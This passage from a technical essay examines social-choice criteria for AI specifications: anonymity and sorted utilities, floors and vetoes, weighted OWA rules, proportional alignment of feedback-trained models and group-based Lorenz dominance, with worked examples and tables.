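Anonymity also limits hidden favouritism. Suppose an official wants to help stakeholder 1 and can attach weights to people. Giving stakeholder 1 a weight of 70% and the others 10% each makes A win with 7.4, ahead of D with 5.4. The official could defend these weights as a technical setting. If the official must instead attach weights to positions in the sorted list, and the weights never increase towards the best-off, no choice of weights makes A the sole winner (shown in an earlier section).

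Sorting keeps the criterion from favouring particular stakeholders, but the official who draws up the list of policies still can. Including A but none of its permutations favours stakeholder 1, and this can't be seen from the scores. The official can also break ties between permutations in favour of a friend. Publishing the unsorted vectors next to the scores would expose both kinds of favouritism.

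Voting theory offers a formal result. Kenneth May proved in 1952 that majority rule is the only way to decide between two options that always gives a verdict and meets three conditions. The rule must treat voters alike (anonymity) and options alike (neutrality), and if the options are tied, one voter's change of mind must break the tie in that option's favour (positive responsiveness). The proof takes three steps:

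1. By anonymity, only the number of votes for each option matters.
2. By neutrality, equal numbers give a tie. Otherwise, swapping the names of the options would leave the count the same but reverse the winner.
3. By positive responsiveness, one extra vote breaks the tie, and further votes for the same option keep it ahead.

The theorem makes majority rule hard to avoid once people accept anonymity, but it is not a reason to accept anonymity. It also applies to ballots, which record what people prefer but not how much they stand to gain or lose.

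### Reasons to keep track of who is who

Miller gives two reasons to depart from anonymity. People may differ in expertise, as when an expert panel includes both a graduate student and a Nobel laureate. They may also differ in bargaining power or legal rights, as when countries accept unequal terms to bring a powerful state into a treaty. Expertise matters when an analyst combines judgements, for instance about how dangerous a system is. But it is no reason to give the expert's welfare more weight, so it doesn't count against sorting utilities. Unequal legal rights do count against it, because a right can entitle its holder to a particular outcome.

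The philosopher Robert Nozick built a theory of justice on such entitlements in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He objected to principles that judge a distribution only by its present structure, because they treat one person having ten and another five the same as the reverse. On his view, a distribution is just if people acquired what they have fairly, or received it from others who freely gave or traded it. In his example, a million people each pay 25 cents to watch the basketball player Wilt Chamberlain, who ends up with $250,000.

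If utilities include the pleasure of watching, ticket sales benefit everyone, so a sorted criterion ranks the outcome with ticket sales higher. After the games, taking Chamberlain's earnings and returning them to the fans would move utility from a better-off person to worse-off ones. The transfer principle favours this, but Nozick would call it a violation of Chamberlain's rights. One can answer that entitlements depend on rules that need a justification. This answer is strongest when an AI system divides something that nobody owns yet, such as spare capacity on a public grid.

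Sorting is more troubling in cases of harm. Judith Jarvis Thomson discussed a surgeon who could save five dying patients by killing one healthy person and transplanting the organs. Suppose surviving has a utility of 10 and dying has 0. The sorted utilities are (0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 10) if the surgeon lets the five die and (0, 10, 10, 10, 10, 10) if the surgeon kills the healthy person. The second vector rank-dominates the first, so every symmetric, increasing welfare function favours the killing. Adding up the unsorted utilities gives the same answer, but the analyst can at least see from them that one person would go from 10 to 0 at the surgeon's hands.

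Most people think the healthy person has a claim not to be killed that the others' gains cannot outweigh. T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) gives such claims a central role by testing principles against the objections that individuals could reasonably raise. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend such contractualist methods for AI, and argue that these methods respect people's individuality better than aggregation does.

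A rule that compares complaints ranks one policy above another if the largest individual loss from choosing it is smaller. Such a rule can produce cycles. Consider three people and three policies with utilities P = (3, 2, 1), Q = (1, 3, 2) and R = (2, 1, 3). Choosing Q over P makes person 1 lose two units, while choosing P over Q makes nobody lose more than one, so the rule ranks P above Q. In the same way, it ranks Q above R and R above P. All three policies have the same sorted vector, so a sorted criterion ranks them equal and avoids the cycle.

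The example shows that impartiality alone does not require sorting. Hall and colleagues define anonymity as the condition that the ranking stays the same if people swap their costs under every policy at once. The rule about complaints satisfies this, since it doesn't matter whether the person with the largest loss is person 1 or person 3. Sorting follows only with further conditions. By a theorem that they restate, suppose a complete ranking without cycles meets these conditions:

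- It prefers a policy that is better for everyone.
- It compares two policies using only people's utilities under those two.
- It is continuous.

The ranking must then come from a single score for each utility vector. Suppose policy x has utilities (8, 2), policy y has (2, 8), and x has the higher score. If the two people swap their utilities under both policies, x has (2, 8) and y has (8, 2), so y now ranks above x. Anonymity forbids this reversal, so the two vectors must have the same score.

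An impartial ranking that also counts individual losses therefore has to give up one of these conditions. Usually it measures losses from a baseline, such as today's policy, so the comparison between two policies depends on a third.

### Ballots, feedback and utilities

*AI of the People* questions whether anonymity is a meaningful requirement for AI systems. People affected to different degrees may deserve different consideration, which anonymity rules out. A system that ignores everybody also satisfies anonymity, because it treats them all alike. The paper instead looks for a condition that guarantees each stakeholder real influence. It starts with participation, which requires that nobody is worse off for stating their preferences. An evaluator could run the system with and without each person's input and count how often the input leaves that person worse off.

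An OWA with positive weights at every position can't be accused of ignoring people, since its score rises whenever one person gains and nobody loses. The strength of the point about exposure depends on what the rule takes as input. *Anonymous voting in a heterogeneous society* (Azrieli, Jain and Kim, 2025) illustrates this with three members of a group who vote on a project. Two have high stakes and are equally likely to gain 10 or lose 100. The third is equally likely to gain 1 or lose 1.

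The best anonymous rule that counts only votes for and against requires unanimity, because a single opponent probably stands to lose 100. The project goes ahead one time in eight, and the expected total gain is 21/8, or about 2.6. An anonymous rule that uses the reported amounts can also approve the project when the reports are 10, 10 and −1, which raises the expected gain to 5. Azrieli and colleagues note that this is almost as much as under the best rule that uses the members' names, so nearly all of the loss comes from ignoring the size of the stakes.

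Sorted utilities reflect the size of the stakes, because someone who loses 100 ends up much lower on the list than someone who loses 1. If the utilities are accurate and on one scale, this answers much of the objection about exposure. The objection still applies when people think exposure itself gives them a claim. For example, residents next to a chemical plant may want more say in its safety policy than distant customers, even if the analyst has measured everyone's losses correctly.

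The members also need a reason to report the amounts truthfully. To give them one, the rule in the example has to approve the project when two members report a gain of 1 and the third reports a loss of 100, a combination that can occur only if someone lies. The rule also relies on everyone knowing the probabilities of each member's gains and losses. No rule could use the amounts if truthful reporting had to be each member's best choice whatever the others did.

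*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) calls the usual way of training language models on human feedback "anonymous". This method fits one model to everyone's choices without regard to who made them. Under the paper's assumptions that utilities are linear in a fixed set of features and that training and use involve the same mix of questions, the model has the same expected effect on each person's welfare as a system that answers each question by copying the choice of one of that question's labellers, picked at random.

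A person's influence on a question is therefore their share of its labels. Someone who labels ten times as many comparisons as a colleague has ten times the influence, so ignoring names does not treat people equally. Wojtowicz and colleagues point out that developers already set these weights when they choose labellers. Pooling also makes sorting impossible, because sorting needs each person's utility.

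One study estimated the individual preferences of 2,387 annotators from an existing dataset of choices between language-model responses, then compared each person's welfare with what they would get from a model that chooses at random. Some people did worse than this baseline under the pooled model, and also under models designed to maximise total welfare or to give every annotator equal influence. A training method that ignores people's identities can therefore harm particular people without anyone noticing.

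If labellers choose without errors, none of them gains by misreporting their preferences to the pooled model. But the model, like majority voting, ignores how strongly people feel. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a large majority with a mild preference can therefore impose an arbitrarily large loss on a minority with a strong one, though they did not find this pattern in any of their four datasets.

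### A checklist for a specification writer

Hall and colleagues treat anonymity as optional. Their design procedure asks the designer to decide whether to keep it, to justify any unequal weights, and to publish the chosen criterion and its parameters as part of the specification. Six questions can guide the decision:

1. **Equal standing.** Does the same gain matter equally, whichever stakeholder in a given position receives it?
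2. **Common scale.** Can the analyst compare both levels and differences of utility between people?
3. **Similar exposure.** Does the system put everyone at risk of roughly the same kinds of loss?
4. **No prior entitlements.** Are there no contracts, property rights, promises or past wrongs that should affect who gets what?
5. **Totals over time.** Does the analyst add up each person's utility over all decisions before sorting?
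6. **Agreed membership.** Do the people affected accept the list of stakeholders?

The table applies these questions to two cases. In the first, from Hall and colleagues, households with solar panels produce more electricity than the local lines can carry, and an operator has to decide whose output to reduce. Assume all the households have the same panels and tariff. In the second, which is illustrative, an AI system controls a dam above a city and can release floodwater into either of two valleys.

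| Condition | Rooftop solar | Dam |
|---|---|---|
| Equal standing | No household has priority | The law gives the city's safety priority over farmland |
| Common scale | A lost kilowatt-hour costs each household the same amount of money | Losses include crops, homes and lives |
| Similar exposure | Every household can lose only income from its panels | Valley residents could drown, while the city risks flooded basements |
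| No prior entitlements | All have the same connection terms | One valley sold the right to flood it, and the other did not |
| Totals over time | The operator can add up a year's losses | Dry years do not make up for a death |
| Agreed membership | Everyone connected to the line | A town across the border has had no say |

Sorting is acceptable in the solar case as long as the operator first adds up each household's losses over time. Cutting the output of houses at the far end of a line often relieves the line most, so the same households could lose on every sunny day. The totals must also count actual losses, not planned ones. In a simulation of household energy use by Hall and colleagues, a plan that minimised the highest total cost gave one household no grid electricity in its first steps and compensated it later. But a controller of this kind carries out only the first step of each plan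 before making a new one, so the compensation might never come. Even a correct result covers only losses from solar panels and does not show whether the same households are worst off in other ways.

The dam fails on every question, and sorting can give a perverse result. The utilities here are for the valley that sold its flooding rights, the valley that didn't, and the city, in that order. Flooding the first valley gives (2, 8, 8), and flooding the second gives (8, 2, 8.1), because the city stays slightly drier. After sorting, the second option rank-dominates the first, so the system would flood people who never agreed to it to give the city an extra 0.1.

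The analyst could try to fix this by including the payment in the first valley's utility. If that raises its utility when flooded from 2 to 3, flooding it gives running totals of (3, 11, 19), against (2, 10, 18.1) for flooding the other, which reverses the ranking. But the criterion then ranks flooding the first valley higher because its people would be left better off than the other valley's would be, not because they agreed to it. If they are poorer to begin with, so that flooding leaves them with 1 even after the payment, the criterion again ranks flooding the valley that didn't agree higher.

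An analyst can repair some failures without giving up sorting, by finding a common scale, adding up utilities over a longer period, or reconsidering who counts. But when people have unequal standing, very different exposure or prior entitlements, the criterion itself has to take some identities into account.

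## Keeping some identities in the criterion

Under sorting, the dam would flood a valley whose people never agreed to it. A specification writer can prevent this by restoring one fact about that valley to the criterion and sorting everybody else as before. Other methods restore more information about identities, up to a separate list for each social group. With each method, either the criterion can no longer rank some policies or somebody has to make and defend extra decisions.

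### Floors and vetoes before sorting

A floor is a minimum utility for a named stakeholder. The analyst first removes every policy that leaves the stakeholder below it, then sorts and compares the rest. A veto works the same way, except that the stakeholder chooses which policies to remove. In the dam example, giving a veto to the valley that never sold its flooding rights leaves only the option of flooding the other valley.

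Suppose stakeholder 2 in the running example has a contract that guarantees a utility of 3. Policy A gives this stakeholder only 2, so it fails, while B, C, D and E pass. C Lorenz-dominates B and D, which leaves C and E, and C again scores higher under the Gini weights. The analyst has to check the guarantee before sorting the utilities. A was the only policy that rank-dominated B, so running that test first would discard B in favour of a policy that the contract forbids.

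A floor set on stakeholder 2's own scale does not depend on how that scale compares with anyone else's, and a verifier can check it with a lower bound on only that stakeholder's utility. If estimates can be wrong by up to 0.5, the verifier can certify that B, C and E meet the floor, but not D, which gives stakeholder 2 exactly 3.

Each stakeholder's expected utility is linear in the variables of the program that Perny and colleagues use, so a floor on one stakeholder's utility adds one linear constraint. In the battery example, a floor of 3 for the remote district makes the system serve that district two times out of three when the battery is charged. The utilities change from (2.4, 2.4) to (1.5, 3), and the Gini score falls from 2.4 to 1.875. Each further unit guaranteed to the remote district lowers the score by another 0.875, and the solver outputs this rate with the solution.

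A lottery can satisfy a floor on expected utility even if some of its outcomes fall below the floor. If the system follows A with probability 7/8 and E with probability 1/8, stakeholder 2's expected utility is exactly 3, but their actual utility is 2 with probability 7/8. A floor that represents a right therefore has to hold in every outcome.

Floors can also conflict. Only A and D give stakeholder 1 at least 5, and only B, C and E give stakeholder 2 at least 4, so no policy on the list meets both floors. If everyone can veto any policy that leaves them worse off than today, only today's policy and its Pareto improvements remain. If today's policy is B, only B remains, because no other policy on the list is a Pareto improvement on it.

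Some rights cannot be expressed as floors. In Thomson's surgeon case, a floor that protects the healthy person's life, applied equally to all six people, also rules out letting the five patients die. The specification has to forbid the act of killing instead of setting a minimum outcome.

### Gains from a baseline

People without a contract may still object to losing what they have. The analyst can count such losses by sorting people's gains from a baseline, as the earlier comparison of scales did with B as the baseline. Other baselines give different results.

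| Baseline | Lorenz-efficient policies when sorting gains |
|---|---|
| None (sorting utilities) | A, C, E |
| A | A, E |
| B | B, E |
| C | A, C, E |
| D | A, D, E |
| E | E |

The baseline survives in every row. Its gains are all zero, so another policy can dominate it only if that policy's lowest gain is at least zero, which means nobody loses. Only a Pareto improvement can therefore remove the baseline, and with many stakeholders there is almost never one, so sorting gains protects whatever policy is already in place.

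Applying the weights to gains instead of utilities does not solve this problem. B ties with E for last place when the Gini weights apply to utilities, but if B is today's policy and the weights apply to gains, B ranks first with a score of 0, ahead of E with −0.5 and C with −1.38.

A more limited way to respect people's present position is to use the baseline only to limit losses. If nobody may lose more than 4 units compared with B, then A and D drop out because stakeholder 2 would lose 6 under A and 5 under D. Comparing the sorted utilities of the remaining policies leaves C and E. Somebody still has to choose the limit, but today's policy gets no special protection against other policies that meet it.

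### Counting some people more than once

Sorting also discards information about which stakeholders are more important. The simplest way to restore it is to count a more important stakeholder as several copies, as is already done for groups of different sizes. If stakeholder 2 is a building with two households and the other three stakeholders have one each, the analyst sorts five numbers instead of four.

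Copies can also be fractional. Suppose each stakeholder has an importance, the importances add up to one, and P(k) is the combined importance of the k worst-off. The k-th worst-off then gets the weight W(P(k)) − W(P(k−1)), where W is the function from population shares to total weight that made an OWA independent of the number of people. *The Weighted OWA Operator* (Torra, 1997) introduced a rule of this form, usually called WOWA, which builds W from an ordinary list of OWA weights by joining the points (k/n, w1 + ... + wk) with straight lines.

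*Using the WOWA operator in robust discrete optimization problems* (2015) notes that the rule becomes an OWA when all stakeholders have equal importance. It becomes a weighted average when the OWA weights are equal, and raising anyone's utility never lowers the score. The table applies the rule with the Gini weights. Its last column instead halves stakeholder 2's utilities and counts everyone once.

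| Policy | Everyone counts once | Stakeholder 2 counts twice | Stakeholder 2's utilities halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.5 | 3.05 | 3.06 |
| B | 3.25 | 3.93 | 2.88 |
| C | 4.25 | 4.18 | 3.38 |
| D | 3.75 | 3.53 | 3.09 |
| E | 3.25 | 4.38 | 2.31 |

Counting stakeholder 2 twice makes E win, although it leaves stakeholders 1 and 3 with a utility of 1. E replaces C as the winner once stakeholder 2 has more than 1.8 times the weight of each other stakeholder. Halving stakeholder 2's utilities instead puts E last. Counting stakeholder 2 twice means that twice as many people live there, while halving its utilities means that the same people need twice as much to be equally well off, so "giving stakeholder 2 double weight" is ambiguous.

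*Weighted Fairness in Multi-User Earth Observation Satellite Scheduling* (2026) sets out four rules for users of unequal weight who share a satellite: maximise the weighted total, maximise the lowest weighted utility, apply leximin to the weighted utilities, or use WOWA. Under any rule that looks first at the lowest weighted utility, multiplying a user's utility by a large weight makes that user look better off and lowers their priority. To favour the user, the rule must divide their utility by the weight instead. Beliakov (2018), in *Comparing apples and oranges*, reviews four ways of putting weights into an OWA, so a specification that asks for a "weighted OWA" must also give the formula.

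Anonymity and the ordinary transfer principle hold only between people of equal importance. Suppose someone who counts three times has 6 and someone who counts once has 4. A transfer of 1 gives both of them 5, but the list of copies changes from (4, 6, 6, 6) to (5, 5, 5, 5), so its total falls from 22 to 20 and its Gini score falls from 5.125 to 5. The transfers that still count as improvements keep the total over all copies constant, so the second person must receive a whole unit for each third of a unit that the first gives up.

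Torra added weights because an OWA treats all sources of information as equally reliable. Reliability is a good reason to weight judgements but, as the last section argued, not people's welfare. If the weights express a claim about whose welfare matters more, somebody has to set them. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* accepts that stakeholder groups may deserve different weights at different stages of development, and proposes setting them democratically, for instance through a deliberative council advised by experts.

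### One party outside the list

Tu and colleagues keep the sorted list symmetric and leave the platform, the most important party, out of it. The platform's reward is a separate term in their objective, and the designer chooses a number λ that multiplies the participants' fairness score. They exclude importance weights on named participants, such as valued customers, because these would break the anonymity their theorem depends on.

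The single number λ is easy to publish, but its meaning depends on the number of participants, because the fairness score is on the scale of one participant's reward rather than everyone's total. With λ = 1, which Tu and colleagues used for fleets of up to 300 taxis, one unit for the platform counts as much as one unit for every driver. If the fairness score is the plain average, the platform counts the same as a single driver only when λ equals the number of drivers, so a regulator would be badly wrong to read λ = 1 as equal treatment.

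### Groups that count by size

A specification can also guarantee groups influence in proportion to their size without saying who belongs to them. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, call this population-proportional alignment. A group is everyone who shares a favourite option, and the system must choose that option with a probability of at least α times the group's share of the population, where α is at most 1. The usual training on human feedback doesn't meet this requirement for any positive α, because when there are two options, 51% support for one is enough to make the system choose it every time.

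Their method works from pairwise comparisons in two steps:

1. For each option, find the rival against which it does worst, and the share of people who still prefer the option. Its own group cannot be larger than that share, because its members prefer it to every rival.
2. Choose each option with a probability proportional to this upper bound.

Suppose 50% of people rank three options in the order X, Y, Z, 30% rank them Y, Z, X, and 20% rank them Z, Y, X. The bounds are 50%, 50% and 20%, so the system picks X and Y each 42% of the time and Z 17% of the time. Every group gets at least 83% of its share. Y gets as much as X because a population with groups of 40%, 40% and 20% could produce the same comparisons. Kim and colleagues prove that with M options no method based on such data can guarantee an α above 2/M for every population.

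In a test on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, a system trained in the usual way chose films that beat a random one in 78% of comparisons, but it gave at least one group's favourite no chance of being chosen. The proportional method's choices beat a random film in only 60% of comparisons, and the method gave every group at least 49% of its share. Under this method, a group that lies can raise its favourite's probability at most halfway from the group's true share to certainty.

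The guarantee does not require utilities to be on a common scale, but it covers only first choices. A group of 10% may get its favourite option one time in ten and its worst option the other nine times. If those outcomes include serious harm, proportional influence does not replace a floor on how bad an outcome can be.

### Sorting within groups

If a specification must not let one group's gains offset another's losses, the analyst can sort each group separately and rank one policy above another only if it dominates in every group. A policy that does so also dominates in the whole population, because the number of people at or below a threshold, or their total shortfall, is the sum of the groups' figures. Splitting a group therefore never allows the analyst to rank more pairs of policies, and often leaves fewer pairs ranked.

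| Groups in the running example | Lorenz-efficient policies |
|---|---|
| All four together | A, C, E |
| 1 and 3; 2 and 4 | A, B, C, E |
| 1 and 2; 3 and 4 | All five |
| 1 and 4; 2 and 3 | All five |
| Everyone separate | All five |

We can calculate how much rarer dominance becomes in larger cases when the criterion keeps group identities. An earlier section showed that, among m people, the first of two random policies rank-dominates the second with probability 1/(m + 1). With G groups of m people and independent utilities, the first dominates in every group with probability (1/(m + 1))^G. The table gives this probability for 100 people divided into equal groups.

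| Groups | Chance that one policy dominates another | Average number of dominated pairs among a thousand policies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 group of 100 | 1 in 101 | 9,900 |
| 2 groups of 50 | 1 in 2,601 | 384 |
| 4 groups of 25 | 1 in 457,000 | 2 |
| 10 groups of 10 | 4 × 10^-11 | 0.00004 |
| 100 groups of 1 | 8 × 10^-31 | 8 × 10^-25 |

The last row is the chance of Pareto dominance, 2^-100. As the criterion restores identities, many-objective degeneracy returns, meaning that almost every policy is efficient. Most of it is back long before each person is in a separate group. With ten groups, any case of dominance on a shortlist of a thousand policies is already extremely unlikely.

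### Ordering groups by need

The analyst can avoid part of this cost if some groups plainly need more than others. Atkinson and Bourguignon (1987), in *Income Distribution and Differences in Needs*, developed a test for households of different sizes, known as sequential generalized Lorenz dominance. It compares amounts of a resource, such as income or hours of electricity, not utilities, which should already reflect needs. The test has three steps:

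1. Put the groups in order, from the neediest to the least needy.
2. Compare the running totals of the neediest group alone, then of the two neediest groups pooled into one sorted list, and so on until the list includes everybody.
3. Rank one policy above another only if it is at least as good in every round and better in at least one.

Suppose the numbers in the running example are hours of electricity, and stakeholders 1 and 3 depend on medical equipment. The first round compares only those two stakeholders' hours, and the second compares everyone's. A, C and D beat B in both rounds, and C beats D, which leaves A, C and E. Sorting the same two groups separately left four policies, because that method compared stakeholders 2 and 4 on their own, and A loses there. If stakeholders 2 and 4 have the equipment instead, C still beats D, but no policy beats B, so B stays.

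The test assumes that an extra hour is worth at least as much to a needier person as to a less needy one with the same number of hours, and that this difference in value does not grow as both get more hours. *Multidimensional inequality comparisons* (Muller and Trannoy, 2012) states similar conditions for income and health, under which compensating the sick is good and matters most for those who are also poor.

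The test works with two groups because total benefit splits into two sums. With U1 as the benefit function of the needier group and U2 as that of the other, total benefit is the sum of U1 − U2 over the needier group plus the sum of U2 over everybody. If U1 − U2 and U2 are both increasing and concave, dominance in the first round makes the first sum at least as high under the dominating policy, and dominance in the second round does the same for the second sum. With more groups, the same split gives one sum for each round.

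The sequential ranking requires the analyst to know only the order of the groups' needs. An equivalence scale instead converts each household's income into an "equivalent" amount so that ordinary Lorenz comparisons apply, as *Welfare comparisons* explains. It ranks more policies but requires a number for how much more each group needs. *Sequential Generalized Lorenz Dominance and Transfer Principles* (Ebert, 2000) derives the sequential ranking from rules about acceptable transfers. A transfer from a less needy person to a needier one who has less counts as an improvement, but a transfer in the other direction never does, however rich the needier person is.

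The original test assumes that both policies leave the same number of people at each level of need. A grid policy that makes people ill breaks this assumption. Nakamura (2017), in *Sequential Comparisons of Generalized Lorenz Curves for Different Demographics*, credits two earlier papers with extending the test to such cases and shows how to check the extended condition with a modified Lorenz curve. Muller and Trannoy say the extension needs a further assumption about utility levels. Their own version also requires health itself to be better distributed in the Lorenz sense. Their conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so the test can miss real improvements.

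### How many groups a specification can afford

Independent draws overstate how many policies remain undominated when groups are large, as they did for one population. In the earlier model with evenly spread utilities, comparing two policies in a large population required only two numbers, the minimum and the average. With G groups, one policy dominates another only if it is ahead on all 2G numbers, the minimum and average for each group. If these vary independently, the average number of undominated policies out of m for d numbers is A(d, m) = A(d − 1, 1)/1 + ... + A(d − 1, m)/m, with A(1, m) = 1.

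| Groups | Undominated policies out of a thousand |
|---|---|
| 1 | 7 |
| 2 | 76 |
| 3 | 270 |
| 4 | 537 |
| 5 | 765 |

A specification that relies on dominance to narrow a list of this length can therefore use only about two or three groups. Many policies can remain even when the list is longer. With three groups, dominance removes more than 99% of a million policies but still leaves about 5,600.

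Separating groups whose interests move together weakens the comparison less, because a policy that is better for one is usually better for the other. It also protects them less. Since the criterion can separate only a few groups, its writer should choose those whose interests conflict and where the law or a promise forbids trading one group's welfare for another's. A person or small group with one clear entitlement does not need a separate list, since a floor protects them without weakening the comparison for anyone else.

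A criterion that distinguishes groups also has to address how welfare is distributed within each group. Tu and colleagues suggest extending their theorem to a finite number of participant types, with people of the same type interchangeable, but they leave open how to balance welfare between types. Their taxi simulation shows that balance within a type can fail at the last step, when the system assigns individual drivers. Assigning the lowest-numbered taxis first gave about the same average reward as assigning taxis at random, but a clearly worse (lower) Gini score.

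A specification with ten groups has to use a score instead of dominance. *Learning Fair Ranking Policies via Differentiable Optimization of Ordered Weighted Averages* (2024) applies an OWA to the total exposure a search ranking gives each group, so it sorts groups instead of people. Such a score can rank any two policies, however many groups there are, but it treats the groups as interchangeable and doesn't measure inequality within them. The writer can instead compute a separate OWA for each group and add the results with fixed weights. This keeps the groups' identities and some concern for the worst-off in each, but the writer then has to decide how much one group's loss counts against another's gain, which is the judgement that separate lists were meant to avoid.
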